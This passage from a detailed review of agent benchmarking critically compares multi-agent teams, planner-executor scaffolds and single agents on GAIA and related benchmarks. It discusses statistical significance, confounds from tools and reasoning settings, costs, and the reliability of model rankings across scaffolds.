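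So the effect of a scaffold depends on the model. The individual terms show that this result comes mainly from the planner and executor, which helped Gemini much more than Opus and hurt Haiku. None of the four terms for the team is significant when crashes count as failures (p from 0.43 to 0.98), so there is no good evidence that the team helped some models more than others.

Excluding crashes changes this. The team then multiplied Opus's odds of a correct answer by about 3.3 and GPT-5.5's by only 1.2, a significant difference. The conclusion that the team suits Claude better than its rivals therefore depends on excluding crashes, which may itself favour the team.

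The prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds was least accurate for the Claude models. Excluding crashed runs, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on Level 1 fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, as predicted. But on Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest Claude model depended on its scaffold at least as much as the weakest.

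Starace suggests two possible reasons. When questions are hard, a poor scaffold may waste more ability in a strong model than in a weak one. Or Opus may have had little room to improve on Level 1, where it scored above 80% with every scaffold. Both could be true, and neither implies that the team in particular helps strong models most.

Across all five models, the results look more like the original prediction. The models gained 11, 10, 14, 6 and 2 points from the team, ordered from the lowest loop score on Level 2 (Haiku) to the highest (GPT-5.5). Starace concludes that the gain depended on the model's family and not its capability, since Haiku and Opus both gained while the two models from other companies did not clearly gain. But the Google and OpenAI models also had the highest loop scores on Level 2. With only one model from each of those companies, the experiment can't separate the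 effect of the company from the effect of a high starting score.

### Different tools, and perhaps different reasoning

The loop also had different tools. Starace ran it with the standard GAIA setup in Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which gave the agent a web browser. The two structured scaffolds instead had a web search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that an improvement over the loop could therefore come from the roles, the tools or both.

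The search tool also varied between companies. According to UK AISI's *Standard Tools*, Inspect by default uses the search built into each company's models, so Claude would use Anthropic's search and Gemini would use Google's. Even if the roles made no difference, the Claude models could have gained more because Anthropic's search was a bigger improvement on the browser than the other companies' search was.

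The comparison between the two structured scaffolds avoids this problem because they had the same tools. These are the team's leads in points over the planner and executor, with 95% intervals and crashes counted as failures:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | +23.3 (13.8 to 32.7) | +20.2 (11.6 to 28.7) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 (−6.9 to 6.3) | +2.3 (−4.7 to 9.7) |
| Opus 4.7 | +5.7 (−0.6 to 12.6) | +4.3 (−1.6 to 10.5) |
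| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.3 (−10.7 to 7.5) | −10.9 (−18.6 to −3.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.6 (−6.3 to 5.7) | −4.3 (−8.9 to 0.8) |

Haiku, the weakest model, did much better with the team, perhaps because the rater sent back poor answers that the executor would otherwise have submitted. Gemini did worse with the team on Level 2. For the other three models, the rater and the repeated planning made no clear difference.

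Opus's large gain over the loop on Level 2 therefore probably comes from something the two structured scaffolds share, such as the initial plan or the search tool. Giving the loop the same search tool and editor would help show which. Until someone runs that test, it would be a mistake to attribute the 14 or 28 points to having a team.

The models may also have differed in how much they reasoned before acting. Starace writes that reasoning was switched off for every model, but this is doubtful for Gemini. According to Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons at the "high" level by default, and the lowest level it supports is "low". GPT-5.5 can be set not to reason, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* page lists "medium" as the default, so leaving the setting blank would not have switched reasoning off.

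By contrast, OpenRouter says developers have to turn on reasoning for Anthropic's models, including Opus 4.7. The Claude models may therefore have run without reasoning while Gemini, and possibly GPT-5.5, reasoned before each step.

Starace's logs are consistent with this. Gemini's reported total exceeds the sum of its listed token types by about 4,000 to 7,000 tokens per run, which is more than its average visible output. Starace attributes the excess to Google's search tool, but hidden reasoning could also explain it.

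If the Claude models were not reasoning, writing a plan and checking the answer would have added some of the reasoning that the other models did anyway. This could explain why the Claude models gained more on Level 2. Tran and Kiela's single agent nearly caught up with a debating team in a similar way.

### Sixteen questions with documents

Starace expected planning to help with attached documents. Only 16 of the 139 questions had one, six at Level 1 and ten at Level 2. The test compares how much the planner and executor gained over the loop on these questions with how much they gained on the rest:

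D = (planner and executor − loop)ₙₒ𝒸ᵤₘₑₙₜₛ − (planner and executor − loop)ₒₜₕₑᵣ

A positive D would support the prediction. Of the ten comparisons (five models on two levels), one supported the prediction, four contradicted it and five were inconclusive. The supporting result, for Opus on Level 1, disappeared without the crashed runs.

The four contradictions are weak evidence too. Two of them come from Gemini and GPT-5.5 on Level 2, where the loop answered every document question correctly, so the planner and executor could only match that score or fall below it. Gemini's D was −22.6 points, but its totals imply that it got 29 of 30 document runs right with the planner and executor and 30 of 30 with the loop. Nearly all of the −22.6 comes from Gemini's 19-point improvement on the other questions.

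Haiku accounts for the remaining two and had the opposite problem. With the planner and executor, it answered only 17% of the Level 1 document questions and 30% of the Level 2 ones, so it may have been unable to handle the documents at all. A fair test would need more documents, and models that succeed with some and fail with others.

### Tool calls, recovery and cost

The structured scaffolds did less work per question. These are the averages for Level 2 across the five models:

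| | Loop | Team | Planner and executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per run | 22.0 | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| Tokens written per run | 4,800 | 3,100 | 2,900 |
| Time per completed run | 151 s | 115 s | 93 s |
| Recovery after a tool error | 38% | 57% | 51% |

The tools may explain much of the difference in calls, because an agent with a browser has to click and scroll through pages that a search tool can summarise in one step.

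Recovery is the share of runs with a tool error that still ended in a correct answer. Starace reports that the structured scaffolds recovered more often on Level 2, but the team's figure is an average over models and includes Haiku's 100%, which comes from a single run. For the three other models with errors under both scaffolds, the team's rates were almost the same as the loop's: 66% and 65% for GPT-5.5, 29% and 29% for Opus, and 33% and 28% for Sonnet. The planner and executor look better with Opus, recovering in 10 of 17 runs (59%) compared with 6 of 21 for the loop, but these are small samples. These results give little evidence that a rater helps a team recover from errors.

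The token counts are more useful because they help check whether teams win by using more tokens. On Level 2, Opus averaged 314,000 tokens per run in both the loop and the team, including the text it read. The other four models used fewer tokens in the team than in the loop. Higher token use therefore can't explain the team's gains in this experiment, unless the logs missed many tokens from searches on the companies' own servers.

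Starace also calculated the cost per correct answer, which is the cost of all the runs divided by the number that succeeded. Failed and crashed runs add to the cost without adding a correct answer. The figures for Level 2 were:

| | Loop | Team | Planner and executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | $0.83 | $0.65 | $0.52 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | $0.82 | $1.20 | $1.01 |
| Opus 4.7 | $0.57 | $0.86 | $0.73 |
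| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.49 | $0.41 | $0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.51 | $0.51 | $0.29 |

Gemini with the planner and executor cost the least per correct answer at both levels, at $0.14 on Level 1 and $0.23 on Level 2. It was also the most accurate combination on Level 2. It gave 43 more correct answers than Gemini with the loop and cost $51 in total instead of $88.

With Opus, the team gave 36 more correct answers than the loop on Level 2 and cost $73 more, or about $2 for each additional correct answer. The team cost more even though it used the same number of tokens, probably because fewer of them came from the provider's cache, where repeated text is cheaper.

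Haiku has a low price per token, but in the loop it used more than four times as many tokens per Level 2 run as Opus, and each of its correct answers cost more.

These costs are estimated from logged tokens and list prices. UK AISI notes that most companies charge separately for web searches, and Starace warns that searches run on the companies' servers do not always appear in the usage records. The structured scaffolds, including Gemini's winning combination, therefore probably cost somewhat more than estimated. The loop is less affected because it used a browser.

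### Do stronger models need teams less?

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* that the benefits of teams shrink as models improve. They point out that teams were built partly to make up for models' weaknesses in handling long texts, remembering information and using tools, and that models such as OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had become better at all three. They propose a hybrid that passes requests between a single agent and a team.

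Starace's results for Opus on Level 2 are only weak evidence against this, because the loop and the team had different tools. The team did better even though the loop scored 56%, well above the 45% at which Kim and colleagues expected teams to stop helping. The comparison with equal tools fits Gao and colleagues' finding better, since the weakest model gained over 20 points from having a team instead of a planner and executor, and none of the others clearly gained.

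That comparison is only partly relevant, because the planner and executor are also two agents with separate roles. Haiku's result may also reflect an unusual weakness in following a fixed plan, since it did worse with the planner and executor than with the plain loop. It is safer to conclude that checking answers helped one weak model than that all weak models need teams.

The finding that scaffolds matter more for strong models on hard questions isn't secure either, but Starace's advice doesn't rely on it. Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold to find out whether a score depends heavily on the setup. On Level 2, Opus scored 56% in the loop and at least 70% in the team, both reasonable setups, while GPT-5.5 scored 76% and 78%. Opus was therefore 20 points behind GPT-5.5 in the loop but at most 8 points behind in the team.

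The choice of scaffold doesn't always matter this much. METR, which evaluates AI models, compared its default scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. It measured the length of tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete, and neither agent did better than the default scaffolds. The choice may matter less when developers have put serious work into every scaffold being compared, whereas Starace's loop was an unmodified default.

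The results may also be contaminated, because Starace used GAIA's public questions. Starace argues that memorization can't explain the results because scores changed with the scaffold. This is a reasonable argument against memorization as the whole explanation, but a scaffold with a better search tool could also find more leaked answers. Starace suggests submitting each combination of scaffold and model once to GAIA's hidden test set.

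Testing whether teams help less as models improve would also require several generations of models from the same company, all with the same tools and reasoning settings. Matching the reasoning settings may mean leaving reasoning on, because according to UK AISI, choosing "none" in Inspect disables reasoning for Opus 4.7 but leaves it on for the newer Opus 5.5.

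## Six published team designs rebuilt on the same tools

Starace's loop had a browser while the team had a search tool, so any difference in their scores could have come from the tools or from the team design. Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, avoid most of this problem by rebuilding six published team designs inside one evaluation framework, BenchAgent. All six use the framework's tools, task-loading code, scorers and token-counting method. Fu and colleagues compare each team with BenchAgent Core, the framework's own single agent. They posted the study in June 2026 and revised it in October, but its main model, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025.

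Core is already a small team by Kim and colleagues' definition. Its manager can take up to 15 steps and can hand web research to a search agent, which can take up to 10. The study therefore mostly tests what a more elaborate organisation adds.

The last two columns give the number of GAIA's 165 public questions that each system solved in one run:

| System | How it works in BenchAgent | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B |
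|---|---|---|---|
| Core | A manager with a search helper | 62 | 51 |
| EvoAgent | Creates up to 16 agents with different prompts for each task and merges up to five of their answers | 60 | 40 |
| LLM-Debate | Two identical agents debate for three rounds, and an aggregator writes the answer | 61 | 29 |
| CAMEL | Two roles without tools talk for up to three rounds, then an agent with tools answers | 65 | 42 |
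| AutoGen | One agent answers and a critic without tools reviews, for up to five rounds | 59 | 31 |
| Jarvis | A controller splits the task among executors and combines their results | 77 | 43 |
| ChatEval | Maths, logic and critical-thinking experts speak in turn for two rounds, and an extractor gives the answer | 63 | 32 |

Before testing on GAIA, Fu and colleagues ran every system three times on ten other benchmarks, with 3,302 tasks in maths, coding, reasoning and question answering. EvoAgent averaged 79.7% and the single agent 76.7%, while the other five teams scored 1.7 to 8.8 points below the single agent. About two thirds of EvoAgent's net gain came from one set of reasoning puzzles, and it did worse than the single agent on five of the ten benchmarks. EvoAgent's agents never discuss the task with each other, so the result is better evidence for making many attempts than for teamwork.

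### Fifteen more tasks on GAIA

With GPT-4.1, Jarvis solved 15 more GAIA questions than the single agent, while the other five teams scored within three questions of the single agent. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers and people reviewed its judgements, so the scores don't depend on GAIA's strict answer format and aren't comparable with leaderboard scores.

Jarvis's 9-point lead over the single agent has a z of about 1.7 and a 95% interval from roughly −2 to +20 points, if the samples are treated as independent. Jarvis is also the best of six teams, and if all seven systems were equally good, the top team would lead the single agent by at least this much about one time in six by chance.

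With Qwen3-32B, every team did worse than the single agent. Jarvis was 8 questions behind, which could be chance, but the gaps for LLM-Debate, AutoGen and ChatEval are too large for that (z between 2.4 and 2.9). Jarvis went from 9 points ahead of the single agent with the other model to 5 points behind with Qwen3-32B. The value of this design probably depends on the model (z = 1.9 for the 14-point swing), though one run with each model is weak evidence.

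Changing the model helped more than using any of the teams. When Fu and colleagues ran the single agent with the newer GLM-5, it solved 108 questions, 46 more than with the older model. That gain was about three times as large as the best team's.

Qwen3-32B was the weakest of the three models and lost the most from working in teams, which is some evidence against the idea that weak models need teams most. But *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a separate benchmark with a changing environment, found that Llama 4 Maverick, a weaker model, did better in a centrally directed team. A weak model may need a team's help but pass messages too unreliably to benefit from it.

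### Comparing two systems question by question

Jarvis also beat ChatEval by 15 questions, 77 to 62, on the 163 questions for which Fu and colleagues could match both systems' records. Here the individual results are available:

| | ChatEval right | ChatEval wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jarvis right | 44 | 33 |
| Jarvis wrong | 18 | 68 |

The two totals alone would again give a z of about 1.7. McNemar's test instead uses only the 51 questions on which the systems disagreed. If the systems were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √51, or 7.1. The observed difference is 15:

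z = (33 − 18) / √(33 + 18) = 2.1

Pairing raises the z-score because the two systems disagreed on only 51 questions. Two unrelated systems with the same totals would have disagreed on about 80, which would have made a lead of 15 more likely to arise by chance.

The result only just passes the usual 0.05 threshold. The formula gives a p-value of 0.036, and an exact coin-toss calculation gives 0.049. If one of Jarvis's 33 questions had gone to ChatEval instead, the exact p-value would be 0.09, and repeated runs of one agent often differ by more than one question. The ChatEval records also come from an earlier batch that ran for more than the main design's two rounds, so the comparison is with a slightly different team, which used 5.7 times as many tokens as Jarvis.

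By the same arithmetic, Jarvis's 15-question lead over the single agent is significant if the two systems disagreed on no more than 58 questions, which is plausible. Correcting for the choice of the best of six teams lowers the limit to 32, and so few disagreements are much less plausible. The disagreements can't be counted because the retained logs for the single agent lack consistent question identifiers.

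### Correct answers that never reached the output

ChatEval's records also show a team losing answers it already had. Fu and colleagues took 371 school maths problems from one run and compared the first expert's answer with the team's final one:

| First expert | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 314 | 36 |
| Wrong | 6 | 15 |

The first expert was right on 350 problems and the team on 320. The team corrected 6 of the expert's 21 wrong answers and abandoned 36 of its 350 right ones, so the probabilities Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calls c and e were 0.29 and 0.10. At those rates, discussion helps only if the expert is right less often than c/(c + e), or about 74% of the time, and this one was right 94% of the time.

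Some of the losses seem to happen after the discussion is over. One problem starts with 3 apples, 5 bananas and 6 oranges, and someone eats 2 pieces of fruit. The first expert and the last recorded expert both answered 12, but the team's output was 10. In a GAIA question about a type of merchant, all the experts in the first round gave the correct answer, "Finance", and so did the maths expert every time it spoke, but the team's output was "clothing".

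Tran and Kiela's theory covers information that agents leave out of their messages, but here the experts had the right answer, and either the extractor model or the code that read its reply changed it. Fu and colleagues can't tell which, because the extractor's reply is missing from the records. A designer could catch many of these cases with a simple check that flags any final answer no agent had proposed.

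This is probably not ChatEval's main problem on GAIA. Fu and colleagues examined 74 of its failures there and traced 58 to the first agent's turn, so at most 16 arose later. They treat these assignments as diagnostic, so the split is approximate.

### Claude Code's 110 questions

Claude Code did far better than the other systems. Fu and colleagues ran it with GPT-4.1 in place of a Claude model and had it form a team with a planner, a solver, a verifier and a writer. It solved 110 of the 165 questions, 33 more than Jarvis (z of about 3.7). Its recorded usage was about 53,000 tokens per question, compared with 332,000 for Jarvis and 460,000 for the single agent.

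The June abstract of *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) presented this as a main result and called such workflows superior. The October revision rightly moves it to a supplementary case study. The Claude Code team had different tools, different software for managing its text and no stated limit on steps, whereas BenchAgent's manager had to stop after 15. The Claude Code team also kept notes and answers in files and worked through questions in batches. Batching may account for part of the low token count, because several questions could share one set of instructions. Any of these differences could have raised the score, with or without four separate roles.

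The logs contain little evidence that the verifier deserves the credit most people would give it. In the four logs that record the team's messages, the verifier made five checks and never sent an answer back for repair. Fu and colleagues list experiments that would help show which features matter, such as bypassing the verifier, fixing the number of agents or turning off the files, each with everything else unchanged.

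It is also unclear where the answers came from. The retained logs contain three web searches in total, while five of the BenchAgent systems averaged about 17 web requests per question. For a question about crocodiles in Florida, the solver gave the correct number and cited a government database, but the published trace shows no search. The logs are incomplete, so some searches may not have been saved.

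The scores by level are odd as well. Claude Code solved 60% of Level 1 questions, 70% of Level 2 and 69% of Level 3, while Jarvis's scores fell from 66% to 43% to 19%. Memorised answers probably don't explain the gap, since both systems used GPT-4.1. The planner read its questions from local files, and GAIA's public validation file lists the answers next to the questions. The first thing to check is whether the answers had been removed from the planner's copies.

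The total alone is not implausible. *OxyGent* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of GAIA's leaderboard from July 2025, where several GPT-4.1 systems scored between 57% and 61% on the hidden questions. But those systems scored much higher on Level 1, between 75% and 87%.

### Whether a rebuilt design is a fair test of the original

Rebuilding the designs removes differences in tools and scoring, but it also removes parts of the originals. Jarvis is modelled on HuggingGPT, in which a language model hands parts of a task to specialised models, such as those for images or speech, but in BenchAgent every executor runs the same general model. ChatEval began as a panel for judging the quality of text, and the rebuilt version solves problems instead. AutoGen is the library behind Magentic-One and many other kinds of team, but the 59 questions under that name tested only one agent with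 one critic.

Fu and colleagues checked four of the designs by comparing official scores with those of independent copies on six benchmarks. On average, the copies came within about 3 points of the official scores for Jarvis and LLM-Debate, 5 for AutoGen and 7 for EvoAgent. The largest gap was nearly 13 points. But the copies ran outside BenchAgent, sometimes with different models, so the check shows that the designs can be copied, not that the BenchAgent versions are faithful.

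AutoGen's coding result suggests that at least one of the rebuilt teams may not match its original design. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the official version scored 77%, the independent copy 78% and the BenchAgent version 61%. The single agent scored 85%. AutoGen's main agent is built on the same core as the single agent, so a critic's feedback would have had to make it abandon many correct programs. The team also recorded only about a quarter of the single agent's tokens, although it should have made more calls. Either the main agent behaved differently inside the team or some of its calls are missing from the count.

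Jarvis's records have a similar gap. Its design has a controller and several executors, but the records show only one model call per GAIA question, so we can't tell from them how much teamwork went into the 77 correct answers.

A shared framework may also favour its own single agent, because its developers wrote that agent's prompts and limits together with the tools. The comparison is a fair test of whether wrapping BenchAgent's agent in a familiar pattern is worthwhile, and for most of these patterns it wasn't. It is weaker evidence about the original systems, which had their own tools and tuning.

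### Three studies that favour teams

Other experiments on GAIA have reached more favourable conclusions. Żywot, Chen and de Rijke (2026), in *Can Small Agent Collaboration Beat a Single Big LLM?*, asked whether small models working together could replace a large one. Ren, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Workflows*, compared CORAL, in which an orchestrator directs the other agents through free-form messages, with OWL, which follows fixed rules. Hu and colleagues built a team in OxyGent, a framework from the Chinese retailer JD.com, by adding one feature at a time. Each study held something different constant:

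| Study | Systems compared | Kept the same | Also changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Żywot and colleagues | Small-model team and larger single agent | Model family, questions | Model size, how each system stores its history |
| Ren and colleagues | Two teams | Models, most agent roles | Prompts, rules for replanning |
| Hu and colleagues | One agent, then a team, then planning, then memory | Questions | Each step includes the previous ones |

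The first version of the small-model study, from January 2026, found that Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters could beat one with 32 billion when only the small models had tools, which is a finding about tools. The revised version, *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), gives the large model tools too. The abstract on the ICLR conference's site says that small teams "consistently outperform" much larger single agents on GAIA-style tasks, but the later abstract says only that they "can outperform" them.

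The revised figures for GAIA itself show a tie between a team of 8-billion-parameter models and a single 32-billion-parameter agent, which both solved 38 questions (23.0%). One 8-billion-parameter agent with the same tools solved 36 (21.8%), so the team and the larger model each added two questions. The agents' scaffold seems to matter more than teamwork or model size. BenchAgent's single agent solved 51 of the same questions with the same 32-billion-parameter model, although some of that difference may come from the more lenient scorer.

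Speed is a better argument for the small team, which took 15 seconds per GAIA question, compared with 53 for the single small agent and 90 for the single large one. The single agents reread their whole history at every step, while the team's orchestrator reads a short summary of the work so far. A single agent could also use such a summary, but the study doesn't test this.

The team's score fell from 38 questions to 22 without web search, 27 without the file reader, 35 without the coder and 36 without the summary. As with Magentic-One, removing an agent also removed its tool, so the large drops show that GAIA requires web search and file reading. *Rethinking Scale* (2026) tested open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and found that single agents with tools gave the best balance of performance and cost. Teams that routed work between agents added overhead and gained little.

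The comparison between CORAL and OWL is better controlled, but it has no single-agent baseline. With Grok 4.1 Fast in every role, each team solved 106 of the 165 questions. When the workers used the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, CORAL solved 105 and OWL solved 91. Ren and colleagues explain the difference with cases such as a search for the birth dates of every winner of the television show *Survivor*. The web agent found all the names but only some of the dates. OWL marked the step as a success and moved on, while CORAL's orchestrator detected that dates were missing and sent another request.

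That is a plausible reason for flexible supervision to matter more with unreliable workers. The evidence is a lead of 14 questions in one run, with a z of about 1.6 if the results are treated as independent. The lead would be significant in a paired test if the two teams' results differed on no more than 51 questions. Several of the researchers also work at Coral Protocol, which develops CORAL.

OxyGent's ablation does start from a single agent. The scores correspond to these totals out of the 301 questions that the leaderboard counts:

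| Version | Score | Questions solved | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 36.21% | 109 | |
| With several agents | 42.19% | 127 | 18 |
| With planning as well | 52.16% | 157 | 30 |
| With memory as well | 59.14% | 178 | 21 |

The step that added agents gained only 18 of the 69 extra questions, which is within the noise (z of about 1.5). A single agent can also plan and keep a memory, but Hu and colleagues added both only after building the team. If they had added them to the single agent first, the team's share of the gain might have been larger or zero. The finished system also mixes DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the step that added agents may also have added models.

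### One agent playing every role

In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues (2026) had one agent carry out all the steps of workflows designed for teams, an experiment missing from these studies. Where the team would call its reviewer, for example, the software adds the reviewer's instructions to the single agent's running conversation, and the same model continues.

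They first prove that a single agent can reproduce a team's behaviour exactly. If all the team's agents use the same model, the single agent can send that model the same instructions and history as the team does at each step. The same input gives the same probabilities for the next message and, by induction, for the whole run. The proof assumes that tools always return the same result for the same request, that the choice of the next role depends only on the visible history, and that both systems make their random choices in the same way.

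The first assumption does not hold on the live web. The experiments also differ from the proof because the single agent sees everything said so far, while agents in a real team often see only part of it. The experiments therefore test whether a shared history does any harm.

Teams of agents mostly did no better than a single agent. Xu and colleagues compared them using GPT-4o mini on six benchmarks of coding, maths and question answering, with workflows from two programs that design them automatically, AFlow and their own OneFlow. With OneFlow's workflows, the single agent scored within a point of the team on all six benchmarks. With AFlow's, it matched the team on coding but scored 1.8 points lower on harder maths problems and 3.7 points lower on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several texts. In a separate test of travel planning with tools, the single agent also matched the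 teams' success rates.

Both versions usually beat a plain prompt. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, AFlow's workflow scored 78.8% whether a team or one agent followed it, compared with 72.6% for the model answering directly. The benefit there came from the sequence of steps, which didn't need separate agents.

The savings are less certain. A single agent can reuse the stored calculations for text it has already read (the KV cache), and on HotpotQA this cut the estimated cost of AFlow's workflow from $1.44 to $0.53. But Xu and colleagues calculated these as ideal costs from the final conversations, because they could not control the cache on OpenAI's servers. When they timed an open model, Qwen3 8B, on their own software, the single agent was slightly faster with AFlow's workflow and slightly slower with OneFlow's.

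They did not test GAIA or long web searches, where a shared history is most likely to become a problem. Their method still provides the baseline that BenchAgent lacks. A single agent could follow Jarvis's plan with the same tools and prompts, and a paired test on the 165 questions would show whether the separate executors helped.

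## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard and the statistical reanalysis of its data

Most of the experiments so far tried a handful of scaffolds with a few models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, released by Princeton University researchers in October 2025, provides a larger set of results, from nine models on nine benchmarks, and records what the runs cost. Hardy and colleagues later used an expanded version of the data to estimate how much a ranking of models depends on the scaffold. Both projects bear on how much we can learn about teams in general from one team and one single agent, though neither was designed to compare teams with single agents.

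### Nine benchmarks and their costs

The October 2025 results cover 21,730 task attempts, which cost about $40,000 to run. The models ranged from the inexpensive Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the researchers ran some of them at two reasoning settings. Three of the nine benchmarks use the web: GAIA, AssistantBench and Online Mind2Web. Online Mind2Web has 300 tasks on live sites, such as finding used Audis built before 2015 and sorting them by price. The other six benchmarks cover programming, science and customer service.

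The harness logged every call to a model, counted the tokens and applied the companies' prices as of 24 September 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash. On average, running one system through a whole benchmark cost $13 for ScienceAgentBench, $368 for GAIA and $452 for Online Mind2Web. The researchers left Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected the run to cost about $20,000, and tested Claude Sonnet 4 instead.

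Higher spending often did not improve accuracy. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* plots each system's accuracy against its cost and draws the Pareto frontier, which connects the systems with the best accuracy for a given budget. The most expensive run was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it for seven. Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of its eight benchmarks when usage was measured in tokens, but for only one when it was measured in dollars. Prices also change quickly (OpenAI has cut o3's by 80% since its release), so anyone comparing a team of agents with a single agent should report both tokens and dollars.

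More reasoning did not reliably help either. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy. The abstract's description of higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs" overstates this result, because the 21 include ties. If the setting made no difference, we would expect at least half of the comparisons to come out equal or lower by chance.

### SeeAct and Browser-Use on the same websites

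On Online Mind2Web, the researchers ran each model in two scaffolds. SeeAct has the model work from screenshots, while Browser-Use is a general framework for controlling a browser. These are the success rates and total costs:

| Model and reasoning setting | SeeAct | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37%, $246 | 40%, $1,577 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, high | 37%, $326 | 39%, $1,610 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 28%, $292 | 38%, $926 |
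| Claude Sonnet 3.7, high | 30%, $368 | 39%, $1,152 |
| GPT-5, medium | 42%, $171 | 32%, $736 |
| o3, medium | 39%, $259 | 29%, $372 |
| o4-mini, high | 32%, $229 | 20%, $298 |
| o4-mini, low | 32%, $162 | 18%, $201 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30%, $271 | 36%, $237 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27%, $5 | 29%, $18 |

The researchers highlight two systems that differed ninefold in cost but by only two points in accuracy. GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 and scored slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use, which cost $1,577. The two-point gap is well within the noise, since the standard error of the difference is about 4 points.

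That comparison changes both the model and the scaffold, but the table also includes the other two combinations needed to separate their effects, as in the invented two-by-two example. Switching from SeeAct to Browser-Use multiplied Sonnet 4's cost by 6.4 and GPT-5's by 4.3, and it lowered GPT-5's score by 10 points. With the same scaffold, Sonnet 4 cost only 1.4 to 2.1 times as much as GPT-5. Most of the ninefold cost difference therefore comes from the scaffold.

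The researchers also report that Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI models in SeeAct. GPT-4.1 is an exception, scoring 30% in SeeAct and 36% in Browser-Use. The OpenAI models that did better in SeeAct were all reasoning models, so the pattern may not depend on which company made the model. Sonnet 4 scored only 2 or 3 points higher in Browser-Use, which could be chance.

The interaction between model and scaffold is larger than its margin of error. GPT-5 scored 10 points higher in SeeAct than in Browser-Use, while Sonnet 3.7 scored 10 points higher in Browser-Use, which makes an interaction of 20 points with a margin of error of about 11. This is enough to reverse a ranking, since GPT-5 beats Sonnet 4 by 5 points in SeeAct but loses to it by 8 in Browser-Use. Across all ten rows, the correlation between a model's scores in the two scaffolds is about 0.06, so the SeeAct results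 are almost no help in predicting which models do well in Browser-Use.

### General-purpose scaffolds and the leaderboard today

The researchers also built a general-purpose agent and compared it with scaffolds designed for particular benchmarks. The general agent can search Google, read web pages, run programs, edit files and query a vision model, and it can take up to 200 steps. The specialised scaffold did better with 9 of 12 model settings on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents repeat the computations in published papers, and with 11 of 12 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. The general agent was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

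The SWE-bench results show that an unsuitable scaffold can badly distort a comparison of models. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 42% of the tasks in the general agent and o4-mini at its low setting solved 6%, but both solved 54% in the specialised scaffold. OpenAI's o3 solved none of the 50 tasks in the general agent and 23 in the specialised scaffold. Since o3 can solve nearly half of the tasks, its score of zero probably reflects a technical mismatch, such as output that the general agent couldn't use.

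As of November 2026, the leaderboard's website, Princeton University's *HAL*, lists 26,597 attempts. The team has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability, so the top entries use models from 2025 and are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

On the website, the team declares CORE-Bench solved after Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, scored 77.8%, or 95.5% after people corrected the marking. The correction added eight passes out of 45 tasks. The best listed result for the older specialised scaffold is 51.1%, but that run used Opus 4.1, so the gap reflects a newer model as well as a new scaffold. That run cost $412, compared with $87 for the one in Claude Code.

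The top three entries on GAIA all use the general-purpose agent. The best of them, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 74.5% at a cost of $178. The 2025 conclusion that general scaffolds lose accuracy came from programming and science benchmarks, and it doesn't seem to hold for GAIA.

### How to calculate the reliability of a ranking

These examples suggest that model rankings depend on the scaffold, but they may not be representative. Hardy and colleagues estimated how strong this dependence is across the whole leaderboard, using 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 scaffolds (again counting each reasoning setting as a separate model).

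Reliability is the share of the variance between models' scores that comes from differences that would persist if the same models were tested again with new tasks and new scaffolds of the same general kinds. The rest of the variance comes from the particular tasks and scaffolds in the first test. With a reliability of 1, the ranking of the models would stay the same, while with a reliability of 0, the first ranking would not help predict the next one.

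Hardy and colleagues fit an equation for the log-odds of success on each attempt. It includes terms for the difficulty of the task, the ability of the model and the quality of the scaffold. It also has terms for pairs, since a model may be unusually good at one task or unusually well suited to one scaffold. They then estimate how much each term varies. The reliability of a ranking of models is

R = σ²ₘ / ( σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₜ/nₜ + σ²ₘₛ/nₛ + σ²ₑ/(nₜnₛ) )

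The symbols are:

- σ²ₘ, the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds
- σ²ₘₜ, the variance from models being better at some tasks than their overall ability predicts
- σ²ₘₛ, the variance from models suiting some scaffolds better than others
- σ²ₑ, the residual, which includes luck and anything peculiar to one model on one task in one scaffold
- nₜ and nₛ, the numbers of tasks and scaffolds in the test

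If every model runs in the same scaffolds, a scaffold's average quality doesn't affect the models' ranking, because a good scaffold raises all their scores.

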